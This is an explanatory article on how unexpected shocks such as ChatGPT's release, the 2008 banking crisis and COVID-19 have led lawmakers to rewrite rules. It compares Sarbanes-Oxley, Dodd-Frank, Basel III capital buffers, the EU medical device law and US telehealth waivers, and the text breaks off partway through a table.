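# How unexpected events rewrite AI regulation, and how to write rules that expect them

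## How unexpected events change rules, and what lawmakers can do in advance

Technology regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official standards that govern how people build, sell and use a technology. Lawmakers write these rules for the technology of their day, and often have to rewrite them after an event they did not foresee. Such an event, called a shock, makes an existing or draft rule look inadequate. A shock can be a banking crisis, a pandemic or a product. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 led European lawmakers to add a chapter to an AI law they were already negotiating. Bracy (2026) reported in *AI risks are here* that in the spring of 2026 an AI model that could find thousands of software flaws turned governments' attention back to the risks of AI, after a year in which several had been loosening their rules.

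### Why rules fall behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The way governments make rules is part of the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes American agencies that must analyse costs and benefits, satisfy White House reviewers and prepare to defend every sentence in court, and that end up avoiding updates to their rules altogether. Legal scholars call this ossification.

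A US law against computer hacking shows how new technology can change what a rule might cover. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, when few people used a computer at work, and the act penalised anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to one. Twenty years later, most office workers had a computer and an employer's policy on its use, so prosecutors and companies could read the clause to cover an employee who checked her private email. Courts disagreed about that reading until the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2021, 35 years after the act passed. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the clause covers people who obtain information they have no right to see, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see.

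In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem that lawmakers would face even if they worked quickly. A government can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms, households and other technologies depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* reproduces his summary, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Those effects are now well known, but so much of the economy depends on the car that it is hard to change.

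Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping a decision correctable costs money, above all for monitoring, and that a planner needs some forecast of the likely mistakes to judge how much to spend. Someone in 1908 could not have budgeted for measuring a kind of pollution that nobody expected. Because foresight comes in degrees, Croy argues, planners should keep some correctable options open without insisting that every option be correctable. The same objection applies to laws, since a procedure for amending a law is worthwhile only if lawmakers have some idea of what they may need to amend.

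Despite the dilemma, industrial countries have brought many hazards under control, including air pollution and the risks of civil aviation, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts. Control came more easily where scientists already understood how the harm arises, even if the technology was new. It came slowly where they had to discover the cause of the harm first, where the harm depends on how people choose to use a product, or where a single name covers many different capabilities. The article places artificial intelligence in the last group, which suggests that AI rules will need more correction than most.

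### Focusing events, and why the chance they create closes

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a sudden, visible shock that draws attention to a problem and so makes action on it possible. In his model, which Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, three streams run separately through a political system: problems competing for attention, proposals developed by experts, and the political mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly.

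Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, later made the idea precise enough to measure. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or group or reveals a possible harm to it, and becomes known to the public and the authorities at almost the same time. The standard example is the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years before it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with ending the deadlock.

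Most opportunities to change policy after an event pass before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to jump to the next problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch, so a workable proposal may have to exist before the event. Public alarm also fades as the costs of acting become clear. In a draft conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes how opponents of change, knowing this, slow the process until the debate has moved from the disaster to the cost of preventing the next one. Birkland's earlier work looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, but the 2019 paper acknowledges that some effects vanish sooner and others take far longer to appear.

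Whether an event changes the rules depends on more than its size. School shootings in the United States get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to new law. At a 2026 conference on AI governance that Bracy covered, Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation" and named timing, public pressure and press reaction as what matters. Research that Signé summarises adds a clear cause and organised groups ready to press for change. Later versions of Kingdon's model also separate the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from the one in which lawmakers decide, since many issues reach the agenda but fail at the decision stage. Even when a new law passes, it does not prove that anyone has learned from the event. DeLeo and colleagues note that many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

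The concept fits some shocks badly. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 falls outside the classic definition because it did not surprise experts, had no single location and went on for years. The launch of ChatGPT is an even odder case because it was sudden and widely known but involved no accident or disaster.

### What followed ChatGPT

One attempt to measure the effect of ChatGPT's launch uses a hand-coded database of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Its compiler compared the number of events with news coverage, taken from the GDELT database, which tracks hundreds of thousands of articles worldwide, and with how often people searched for the subject on Google. The database shows 0.15 regulatory events on AI a month before the launch, or about two a year, and 1.00 a month after it. If the database covers every month of those eleven years, that is about 14 events before the launch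 and 37 after it.

The rise is large, but it does not prove that ChatGPT caused the rules, because several things rose together. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* shows news coverage and searches following nearly the same curve in the first weeks. The compiler's statistical tests could not determine whether public attention drives regulation or whether attention, news and rules all climb with the technology. Once the compiler allowed for search interest, the volume of news added nothing to the prediction. This is consistent with public attention linking events to rules, but does not establish it. Some of the later events were also already in preparation, since the European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021. The count covers regulatory events of any kind, so it measures activity and is a poor guide to how much the rules changed.

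The tone of the coverage also doesn't easily fit the idea that fear drives regulation, since news about AI was at its most positive when rule-making accelerated. Similarly, 2024 research that Signé cites found that public discussion of AI on social media led members of Congress to pay attention when it was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics.

How fast a government reacted to ChatGPT depended a good deal on the powers it already held. Italy's data-protection authority used existing EU privacy law to restrict the service about 120 days after its release. China built on earlier rules for algorithms, and its generative AI rules took effect after 258 days. President Biden signed an executive order on AI after 334 days. EU negotiators took a little over a year to agree on the text of the AI Act, starting from a proposal that was already 19 months old when ChatGPT appeared.

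### How the EU and the United States make rules

In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all laws. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect, and to the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments sit. Each body settles its own position and may rewrite the draft heavily. Negotiators for Parliament and Council then meet the Commission behind closed doors in a trilogue to settle the final text, and both bodies vote on the result. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) dates the Commission's proposal for the act to April 2021, the Council's position to December 2022, Parliament's to June 2023 and a provisional trilogue deal to 9 December 2023. The act entered into force in August 2024. Negotiators can still write a response to a shock into the draft until the trilogue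 ends, but once the law is in force, an ordinary amendment has to begin again with a new Commission proposal.

American federal rules come in three main forms: statutes, executive orders and agency rules. A bill becomes a statute when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Passing a statute is hard, and repealing one is just as hard. Members of the 2023–2025 Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI, by a count that Dickinson cites, and almost none became law. An executive order directs federal agencies, within powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. It needs only the president's signature, and the next president can revoke it the same way. President Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 AI order in January 2025. An agency rule binds companies directly. An agency can issue one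 only under authority from Congress, and it must normally publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons for the final version, which a court may then strike down. Withdrawing a rule normally takes the same steps. An agency may skip the comments if it can show "good cause", as in an emergency.

### Broad wording or built-in change

Lawmakers can prepare for surprises by wording a law broadly enough to fit later technology without amendment, an approach called future-proof regulation. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which Montana tried for a few years in the 1990s. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow noted that rules take more work to write, because their authors must decide everything beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, because someone must decide later. Standards can last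 a long time, and Larsson and colleagues observe that Sweden still uses a Contracts Act from 1915. Dickinson goes furthest, arguing that the general law on fraud, property and injury already covers most of what new technology can do, while laws about a particular technology age quickly and tend to favor the large firms that help to shape them.

Broad wording has a mixed record, however, and some of the evidence against it comes from Dickinson's own article. Congress tried to keep the Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but home video recorders soon led to disputes that lawmakers had not imagined. The trouble with the hacking law came from a phrase loose enough to give prosecutors wide discretion. Broadly worded laws still need updating, but judges have to do it, and they can act only when a suitable case reaches them.

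Under adaptive regulation, lawmakers instead write specific duties and include a procedure for changing them as conditions change. The AI Act does this through codes of practice, technical standards and several powers for the Commission to adjust the details. Larsson and colleagues regard such flexibility as unavoidable in a law on AI, but they note that it makes the law less predictable, since a company cannot plan for duties that may change. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared the procedures for change in four official frameworks, including the AI Act and Biden's order, and found that none specifies what information should prompt a change. The frameworks lack triggers, which are measurable conditions, fixed in advance, that start a regulatory step. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a fault, because nobody can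 list every contingency. But without triggers, someone still has to decide when to act, and they may do so only after a shock.

Four tools allow rules to change in an orderly way. A delegated act is a binding measure by which the European Commission changes or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law, under powers granted by that law. A sunset clause makes a law or a power expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes under relaxed rules. Emergency powers written in advance let a government act at once in the kinds of crisis the law describes.

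The cases range from bank accounting to chatbots, and five questions make it possible to compare them:

1. What was the text before the shock? Sometimes there was a law in force, sometimes only a draft, and a draft is much easier to change.
2. What did lawmakers change in it? A new duty differs from a new deadline, and both differ from a speech about the need for reform.
3. How long did the change take, counted from the shock to the binding text and, where the dates differ, to the day the duties began?
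4. Had somebody already proposed the fix? If so, the shock supplied the votes and the idea was older.
5. Could lawmakers undo the change, and did anything in the text oblige them to look at it again?

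## Financial crises: Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and Basel III

Scholars have argued for decades about whether crises produce good or bad financial law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the banking crisis of 2008. Central banks and bank supervisors from the leading economies responded to the 2008 crisis with Basel III, an agreement in which some requirements rise and fall with financial conditions.

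### Two laws and their older parts

Enron, an energy trader that had hidden debts and inflated its profits, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The telephone company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting in June 2002. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Only three members of the House voted against the final text, and no senators did. The act created a board to oversee American accountants, who had largely regulated themselves until then, and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. It also required an outside auditor to report on each company's internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors and fraud, and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

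The idea of a consulting ban was at least two years old. Arthur Levitt, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, had proposed something close to it in 2000. The big accounting firms and their allies in Congress objected, and that November the SEC settled for a milder rule that relied mostly on disclosure. That same year, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for the audit. The Enron scandal later won the ban votes that Levitt had lacked.

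The Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that research gave little support to several "off-the-rack" ideas in Sarbanes-Oxley, including limits on auditors' services, independent audit committees and the certification of internal controls. In *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she found four studies of whether independent audit committees improve a company's performance, and none showed any relation. That is a fair criticism of the remedy, although Congress was trying to prevent fraud rather than raise profits.

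The Dodd-Frank Act took longer. President Obama signed it on 21 July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The act placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including regular stress tests that estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Another provision, the Volcker rule, bars banks from trading securities for their own profit. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other loans.

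Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, called for an agency of this kind in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. She argued that a family could not buy a toaster likely to burst into flames but could buy a mortgage with a high chance of ruining them. A University of Sheffield paper, *Dodd-Frank*, attributes the bureau's survival in Congress to divisions within the financial industry, which made the opposition ineffective. Warren had suggested a commission, but Congress created a bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with a single director whom the president could not freely dismiss. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, partly because the arrangement had little precedent.

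Another old idea in Dodd-Frank fared worse. Section 971 authorised the SEC to let shareholders put their own candidates for a company's board on the company's ballot. The SEC had worked on such a rule for more than a decade, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2011 because the agency had not properly weighed its costs and benefits.

### Romano's iron law

Romano sees a pattern in these laws. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes an "iron law" that runs in four steps:

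1. Congress passes major financial laws in response to crises, when there is little reliable information about what went wrong.
2. Members need something they can pass quickly, so they adopt proposals that advocates already have to hand, often designed for some other problem.
3. The remedies prove flawed, partly because financial firms change what they do faster than anybody can write rules about it.
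4. The flaws remain, because American lawmakers find it hard to revise or repeal a statute.

Dodd-Frank illustrates the early steps of her argument well. *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts that Barney Frank, who led the House's work on the bill, opposed a commission on the causes of the crisis as a "distraction". He accepted it once he was sure that it would report after the law had passed, which it did in January 2011. The act requires firms that bundle mortgages into securities to keep 5% of the riskier ones, so that they have a stake in the loans being sound. But banks had kept many mortgage securities before the crisis, and the losses had threatened those banks' survival. Congress did little about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that guaranteed and bought mortgages on a vast scale. It did include a requirement to disclose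 the use of minerals from war zones, an idea that had stalled on its own.

The House also hurries its procedure in a crisis. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares how the House handled important banking bills. Crisis bills often had no hearing, and party leaders often brought them to a vote under rules that let the leaders block amendments. Outside crises, important bills usually came up under open rules or by general agreement.

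For the last step, Romano lists how long Congress took to correct laws that many people thought defective. It took decades to repeal the 1933 separation of commercial from investment banking, 11 years to make small changes to a 1977 law against foreign bribery, and eight years to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's rule on auditors and internal controls. One reason for the delays is that big firms adapt to a costly rule and may even profit from it. Lloyd Blankfein, when he ran Goldman Sachs, said that regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

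### How far the numbers support it

The figures Romano cites most often describe the size and slow progress of the laws. Sarbanes-Oxley runs to 66 pages and Dodd-Frank to 848, while the two founding statutes of American banking regulation, from 1913 and 1933, have 31 and 37. She acknowledges that the older pages hold more text because their margins are narrower, but that can't explain why Dodd-Frank is more than twenty times as long as either of them. Length is still a poor measure of quality, because a long law may be muddled or may be precise about a complicated industry.

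Dodd-Frank also required 398 new agency rules and set 280 deadlines for them. After four years, all 280 dates had passed and agencies had missed 45%, about 126. They had finished 52% of the 398 rules and had not yet proposed 24%. Congress asked for more than agencies could deliver on time, but these figures do not show why the work was late. In her 2014 paper, Romano blames both the volume of rules and intensive lobbying by the firms affected, while in her essay she puts most of the blame on the statute. If lobbying was the main cause, the delay supports her critics as much as it supports her. The figures also cover only one law, so they cannot show that laws written after a crisis are worse than others.

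Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, compared 25 banking statutes passed between 1927 and 2010 that the federal deposit insurer had listed as important. She classed ten as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during, or within two years after, one of three crises (the Great Depression, the savings-and-loan failures of 1984 to 1991 and the crash of 2007 to 2010). The crisis laws averaged 1,220 uses of words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", compared with 339 in the other laws. They also averaged 612 uses of words that mark conditions and exceptions, a rough sign of complexity, compared with 218 in the others.

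Both differences are large and persist after allowing for a general trend over time. She also estimates that the odds of Congress passing an important banking law in a given year were nearly four times higher in a crisis period. But 15 of the 25 laws passed in calmer years, which does not fit her 2014 paper's statement that enactment is "invariably crisis driven". Her 2024 version makes the more modest claim that Congress always responds to a financial crisis and that its response adds more regulation than laws passed in calmer times do.

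The savings-and-loan failures produced six of the ten crisis laws, yet restrictive words in banking regulations grew by about 2.4% a year in that period, compared with 12% around the Depression and 10.8% around the 2008 crisis. Romano considers several explanations for the difference, including divided party control of government, and finds none fully satisfactory. The test excludes Sarbanes-Oxley because that law applies to all listed companies, not only banks.

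A rival study, *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge and Conti-Brown, 2022), ranked laws by how often later texts cite them, much as a search engine ranks web pages. It found a strong link between crises and major laws in securities, but a much weaker one in banking. Romano disputes this way of choosing laws. The evidence for the iron law is therefore weakest in banking, where it depends on which laws count as major.

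The idea that Congress simply adopts existing plans also has critics. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), which shares an author with Ohlrogge's study, follows seven laws from the founding of the Federal Reserve in 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020. Crises prompted some major laws, but so did close elections and a giant bank merger. Advocates mattered in every period, but few got their proposals through without substantial changes, as the consumer bureau illustrates. On this account, the laws were experiments assembled by temporary coalitions rather than simply existing plans, though this does not show that the experiments were well designed.

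### Coffee's reply

Romano would have Congress put expiry dates in crisis laws. John Coffee of Columbia Law School draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history. In normal times banks shape the rules, because they are few, rich and well organised, while investors and bank customers are so numerous and scattered that each has little reason to organise. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a crisis interrupts this by making it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise the public. Without a crisis, in his view, the reform would not pass. Once the anger fades, the industry goes back to shaping the details, agencies hesitate over the rules, enforcement weakens and Congress trims the law. He calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve.

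Coffee and Romano disagree about Sarbanes-Oxley's internal control audits. The act asked auditors to "attest to and report on" managers' assessment of internal controls. In 2004 the new oversight board interpreted that phrase as requiring a full audit, which was expensive for small companies. The board later relaxed its standard, and Congress exempted more companies in 2010 and 2012. Coffee sees a flaw that was corrected quickly, while Romano sees eight years of needless cost. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, Romano adds that Congress forced the board to relax the standard.

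Events in 2018 supported Coffee's account. That May, nearly eight years after Dodd-Frank, Congress raised the threshold for automatic strict supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) lists other losses: looser limits on trading, a weakened consumer bureau, and limits on bankers' bonuses that agencies had drafted but never adopted. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low but thinks $250 billion may be too high. He attributes the retreat partly to the way control of Congress can pass to a single conservative party. But the 2018 law passed the Senate 67 to 31 with Democratic votes, which better fits his point that politicians of both parties like easy credit.

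In a later paper, Romano argues that the record contradicts the sine curve, because the number of restrictive words in banking regulations grew over a century and soon recovered from a dip in the late 1990s. But her data end in 2015, three years before the rollback, and word counts would also have missed much of it. When Congress raises a dollar threshold, dozens of banks can escape a duty while "shall" appears in the rules just as often. Word counts also stay the same when an agency stops enforcing a rule.

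Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it below the new threshold for automatic strict supervision. It lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits, and it had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, whose value fell as interest rates rose. Depositors, most of them with balances far above the insured limit, rushed to withdraw, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, using a power reserved for threats to the financial system.

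The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who had been slow to make the bank fix its problems. It also found that the looser rules adopted after the 2018 law had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive. Under the old threshold, the bank would have faced tighter liquidity requirements and earlier stress tests, though those might not have been enough. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, but the bank's trouble came from rising rates.

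The aftermath fit neither theory well. Over the next two years, Congress held hearings but passed no law to restore the old threshold. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements, including a rule that would make banks with more than $100 billion in assets count losses on bonds they had not yet sold. Banks campaigned hard against the package, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve official in charge of it announced a much smaller version. Coffee would expect the industry to resist, but this time it succeeded before any reform had passed. The government contained the bank failure in a few days, and public anger apparently did not last long enough to force reform.

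McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, thinks both sides are partly right. Regulation ought to tighten in a boom, when debts are building up, and ease after a crash, when the economy needs credit. Politics tends to produce the reverse, because people give too much weight to recent events. He concludes that the United States gets the overall level of regulation roughly right over time but the timing wrong. One remedy he considers is an automatic trigger, which would spare officials from making unpopular decisions during a boom.

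### A buffer that follows the credit cycle

Basel III includes something close to that. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres. Its standards are not binding until governments adopt them. In December 2009 the committee outlined a buffer linked to the credit cycle, and in mid-2010 it put a detailed version out for comment. The final agreement followed in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman's failure, and banks had until 2019 to comply in full. Here too the principle had a precedent, as Spain had made its banks set aside more money in good years since 2000.

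The requirement concerns capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The rules set it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Above the minimum, every bank must hold a conservation buffer of 2.5%. A bank whose capital falls into this buffer can keep operating, but a formula limits its dividends and bonuses more tightly as its capital shrinks. The countercyclical capital buffer widens the conservation buffer when lending has grown too fast, normally by up to another 2.5%.

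The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives a method for calculating a suggested rate. An authority first divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of the economy, and multiplies by 100. It then estimates the long-term trend of that ratio with a statistical filter that uses only data available at the time and gives more weight to recent years. The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus its trend, in percentage points. For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the last step is:

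**suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8**

The guide is zero when the gap is 2 points or less and 2.5% when it is 10 or more. If credit is 156% of GDP and its trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points, halfway between 2 and 10, so the guide is 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in that country, would need an extra €2.5 billion of capital. A bank that lends in several countries faces a weighted average of their rates, so one with 60% of its lending there and the rest in countries with a zero rate would face 0.75%.

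The committee tested other warning signs before choosing the gap. House and share prices rose before crises, but they fell back so early that they would have released the buffer before the trouble arrived. Bank profits gave good warning in some countries and poor warning in others. Low losses did not help, because they look much the same in a healthy expansion and a reckless one. The committee also set the 2-point and 10-point limits by looking at past banking crises, so the formula depends on a judgement about history.

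Authorities do not have to follow the guide, so it is not quite a trigger. According to the guidance, the gap "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times", and authorities should weigh other evidence and explain their decisions. They should review the rate at least every quarter. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise capital, while cuts take effect at once.

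Regulators have often departed from the guide. After a long boom and a crash, the credit trend stays high for years, so the gap can remain negative even when lending looks risky again. British credit was still far below its calculated trend in the late 2010s, so the guide gave a buffer of zero. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee nevertheless set the buffer at 1% and planned to raise it to 2%, because it wanted a buffer it could cut in a downturn. The Federal Reserve adopted the buffer in 2016 but kept it at zero. The Basel Committee's current standards, published on the Bank for International Settlements website, also allow a narrower buffer aimed at a single kind of lending, such as home loans.

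Economists disagree about how good the credit-to-GDP gap is. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms have merit, especially on measurement, but finds that the gap remains a robust single indicator of growing weakness across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, studied EU countries for the International Monetary Fund and examined whether the buffer would have covered the loan losses that banks later suffered. The gap was not always the best guide for this purpose. An indicator that gives useful warnings can still be a poor guide to how much capital a bank will need.

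### The release of March 2020

The buffer was first widely used in a downturn during COVID-19, a shock its designers had not had in mind. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero and said it expected to keep it there for at least a year. Sweden went from 2.5% to zero, Norway from 2.5% to 1% and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. These cuts came within days and needed no new legislation. The United States had no buffer to release.

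Applying the formula mechanically could have done harm. Suppose credit stands at 150% of GDP, exactly on its trend, and lockdowns reduce annual output by 10% while debts stay the same. The ratio jumps to almost 167%. The trend barely moves at first, so the gap between them goes from zero to well over 10 points, and the formula gives the maximum buffer during a slump. A decade earlier, the committee had warned authorities not to follow the formula when the ratio rises only because GDP has fallen. Its advice to use judgement helped in a crisis that had nothing to do with excessive lending.

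The release's effect on bank lending is harder to establish. The Bank of England estimated that its cut could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, but it was uncertain whether banks would use that capacity. Governments guaranteed loans and central banks supplied cheap money in the same weeks, so the buffer's effect is difficult to separate from theirs. Labonte (2022), in the Congressional Research Service report *Financial Regulation*, counts the spring of 2020 as the second major episode of US financial instability this century and notes that federal support was again overwhelming in scale.

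Research at the European Central Bank suggests that banks with capital only just above their required buffers lent less to companies during the pandemic than banks with plenty to spare. Banks may dip into the conservation buffer in bad times, but they are reluctant to because of the limits on dividends and the signal to investors. Releasing the countercyclical buffer avoids both problems, but only if its rate was above zero to begin with. Several authorities have since adopted a positive rate for normal times. Britain's is 2%, which the Bank of England had restored by July 2023. This makes the buffer more useful against surprises and reduces reliance on the formula.

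### Surcharges for the largest banks

Another post-crisis rule leaves officials less choice. The failure of a very large bank can bring down others, so in 2011 the Basel Committee agreed on an extra capital requirement for global systemically important banks, the ones whose collapse would do the most damage worldwide. Supervisors score each bank every year on its size, its links to other financial firms, its complexity, its cross-border business, and how hard it would be to replace as a provider of services such as payments.

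A bank's overall score is the average of its scores in the five categories. Its score in each category is roughly its share of the total for all the large banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. A bank that scores 300, 250, 150, 200 and 350 has an average of 250, for which the table gives a surcharge of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets.

| Average score | Extra capital, as % of risk-weighted assets |
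|---|---|
| Below 130 | none |
| 130–229 | 1.0 |
| 230–329 | 1.5 |
| 330–429 | 2.0 |
| 430–529 | 2.5 |
| 530–629 | 3.5 |

No legislature has to vote when a bank grows into a higher band. International regulators publish the list each November using the previous year's data, and a higher surcharge takes effect 14 months later. Supervisors can override a score only in exceptional cases. The last increase in the surcharge is steep, to discourage the biggest banks from growing further.

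The formula also scores each bank by its share of a total, so the scores do not change if all the large banks double in size together. The Federal Reserve calculates a second score for American banks, which uses fixed multipliers and takes account of short-term borrowing, and it applies whichever surcharge is higher. The second score rises as banks grow, but it also rises with inflation, which gives banks reasonable grounds to complain.

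The bands also give banks a reason to hold down their scores. In the table, a bank that scores 230 instead of 229 must hold extra capital equal to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and for years most of the data came from the last day of the financial year. Some banks cut back certain business in the final weeks of the year and rebuilt it in January. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the whole year instead.

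## COVID-19: technology rules postponed and suspended

Bank supervisors could release banks' capital buffers within days in March 2020 because the rules already gave them that power. Few technology rules included a similar power. As the pandemic spread, European lawmakers postponed a medical device law that was about to take effect, while American officials suspended limits on remote medicine and stopped enforcing parts of health-privacy law. Governments also launched apps to trace infections, mostly under unchanged privacy laws. The EU was preparing its first AI law in the same months, and the pandemic delayed that work a little.

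### The Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies to products from surgical masks to pacemakers, and to software that its maker intends for medical use. The Commission was already revising its medical device directives from the 1990s when, in 2010, French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal made the revision urgent, but lawmakers did not adopt the MDR until April 2017, and they set 26 May 2020 as the day it would start to apply.

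For all but the simplest devices, an independent certifier called a notified body must check that the product meets the rules (a conformity assessment) before the maker can sell it. The MDR set stricter standards for notified bodies too, so each had to reapply for permission to work. It also gave them more to do, especially on software. Companies could often declare that their own diagnostic apps complied with the old directives, but the MDR generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

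On 3 April 2020, the Commission proposed postponing the MDR by one year. Parliament approved the proposal on 17 April, the Council followed on 22 April, and the law took effect on 24 April, 32 days before the MDR was due to apply. To move that fast, lawmakers waived the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a draft EU law. Most of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices* (2020) replaces 2020 with 2021.

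Lawmakers also brought Article 59 of the MDR into force at once, more than a year before the rest of the regulation, so that the Commission could respond to shortages across the EU. The article allows a national authority to let a device onto its market without a conformity assessment when public health requires it, and allows the Commission to extend that permission to the whole EU. The old directives provided only for the national permission. Lawmakers had written Article 59 in 2017 with no particular emergency in mind.

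The official reason for the postponement was the pandemic. Hospitals and authorities had no staff to spare for a complicated new law, and lawmakers feared shortages of masks and intensive-care equipment. But the MDR was already in trouble before the pandemic. Sidley's *Moved Date of Application* (2020) describes its implementation as "slow and affected by delays and uncertainties". More than 50 certifiers had worked under the old directives, but in April 2020 only about a dozen were authorised under the new law. Germany and Ireland had warned other governments about the problem in June 2019, and the Commission had resisted calls for a general delay. In December 2019 lawmakers used a corrigendum, a procedure meant for correcting errors in a published law, to give some devices more time. Low-risk devices that the MDR had moved into a higher class, including much software, got until May 2024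 to comply.

The later extensions make it easier to separate the causes of the delays. The April 2020 law kept the May 2024 deadline, as though the crisis had only interrupted a workable plan, but the plan didn't work. By October 2022 makers had filed 8,120 applications for certificates under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 1,990, while about 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In March 2023 lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the maker had applied for a new certificate by May 2024. They had already granted extra time in January 2022 under the sister regulation on diagnostic tests, which had even fewer certifiers.

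The pandemic explains why the EU agreed in three weeks to a delay it had refused the year before. It also added to the backlog, because certifiers could not easily inspect factories during lockdowns, but the longer extensions that followed came mainly from a shortage of certifiers that was already visible in 2019. The EU met a similar problem with the AI Act. The text of its 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex gives late technical standards and late arrangements for conformity assessment as reasons for changing the law. Medical software falls under both the MDR and the AI Act, and the Commission has proposed taking medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk rules and leaving their assessment to the MDR, as Medical Device Network reported.

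### Telehealth, health privacy and emergency devices in the United States

Before 2020, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, paid for few video appointments. The patient generally had to live in a rural area and travel to a clinic to make the call. Senators proposed loosening these limits in 2016, in a bill called the CONNECT for Health Act. On 6 March 2020, Congress gave the health secretary power to waive them, and Medicare began paying for video visits at home within two weeks. Remote visits by Medicare patients rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

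The waivers depended on the declared public health emergency, which health secretaries renewed for up to 90 days at a time until 11 May 2023. Congress did not want patients to lose remote care when the emergency ended, so it began extending the waivers by statute.

| Extension signed | Waivers to run until |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the emergency ended |
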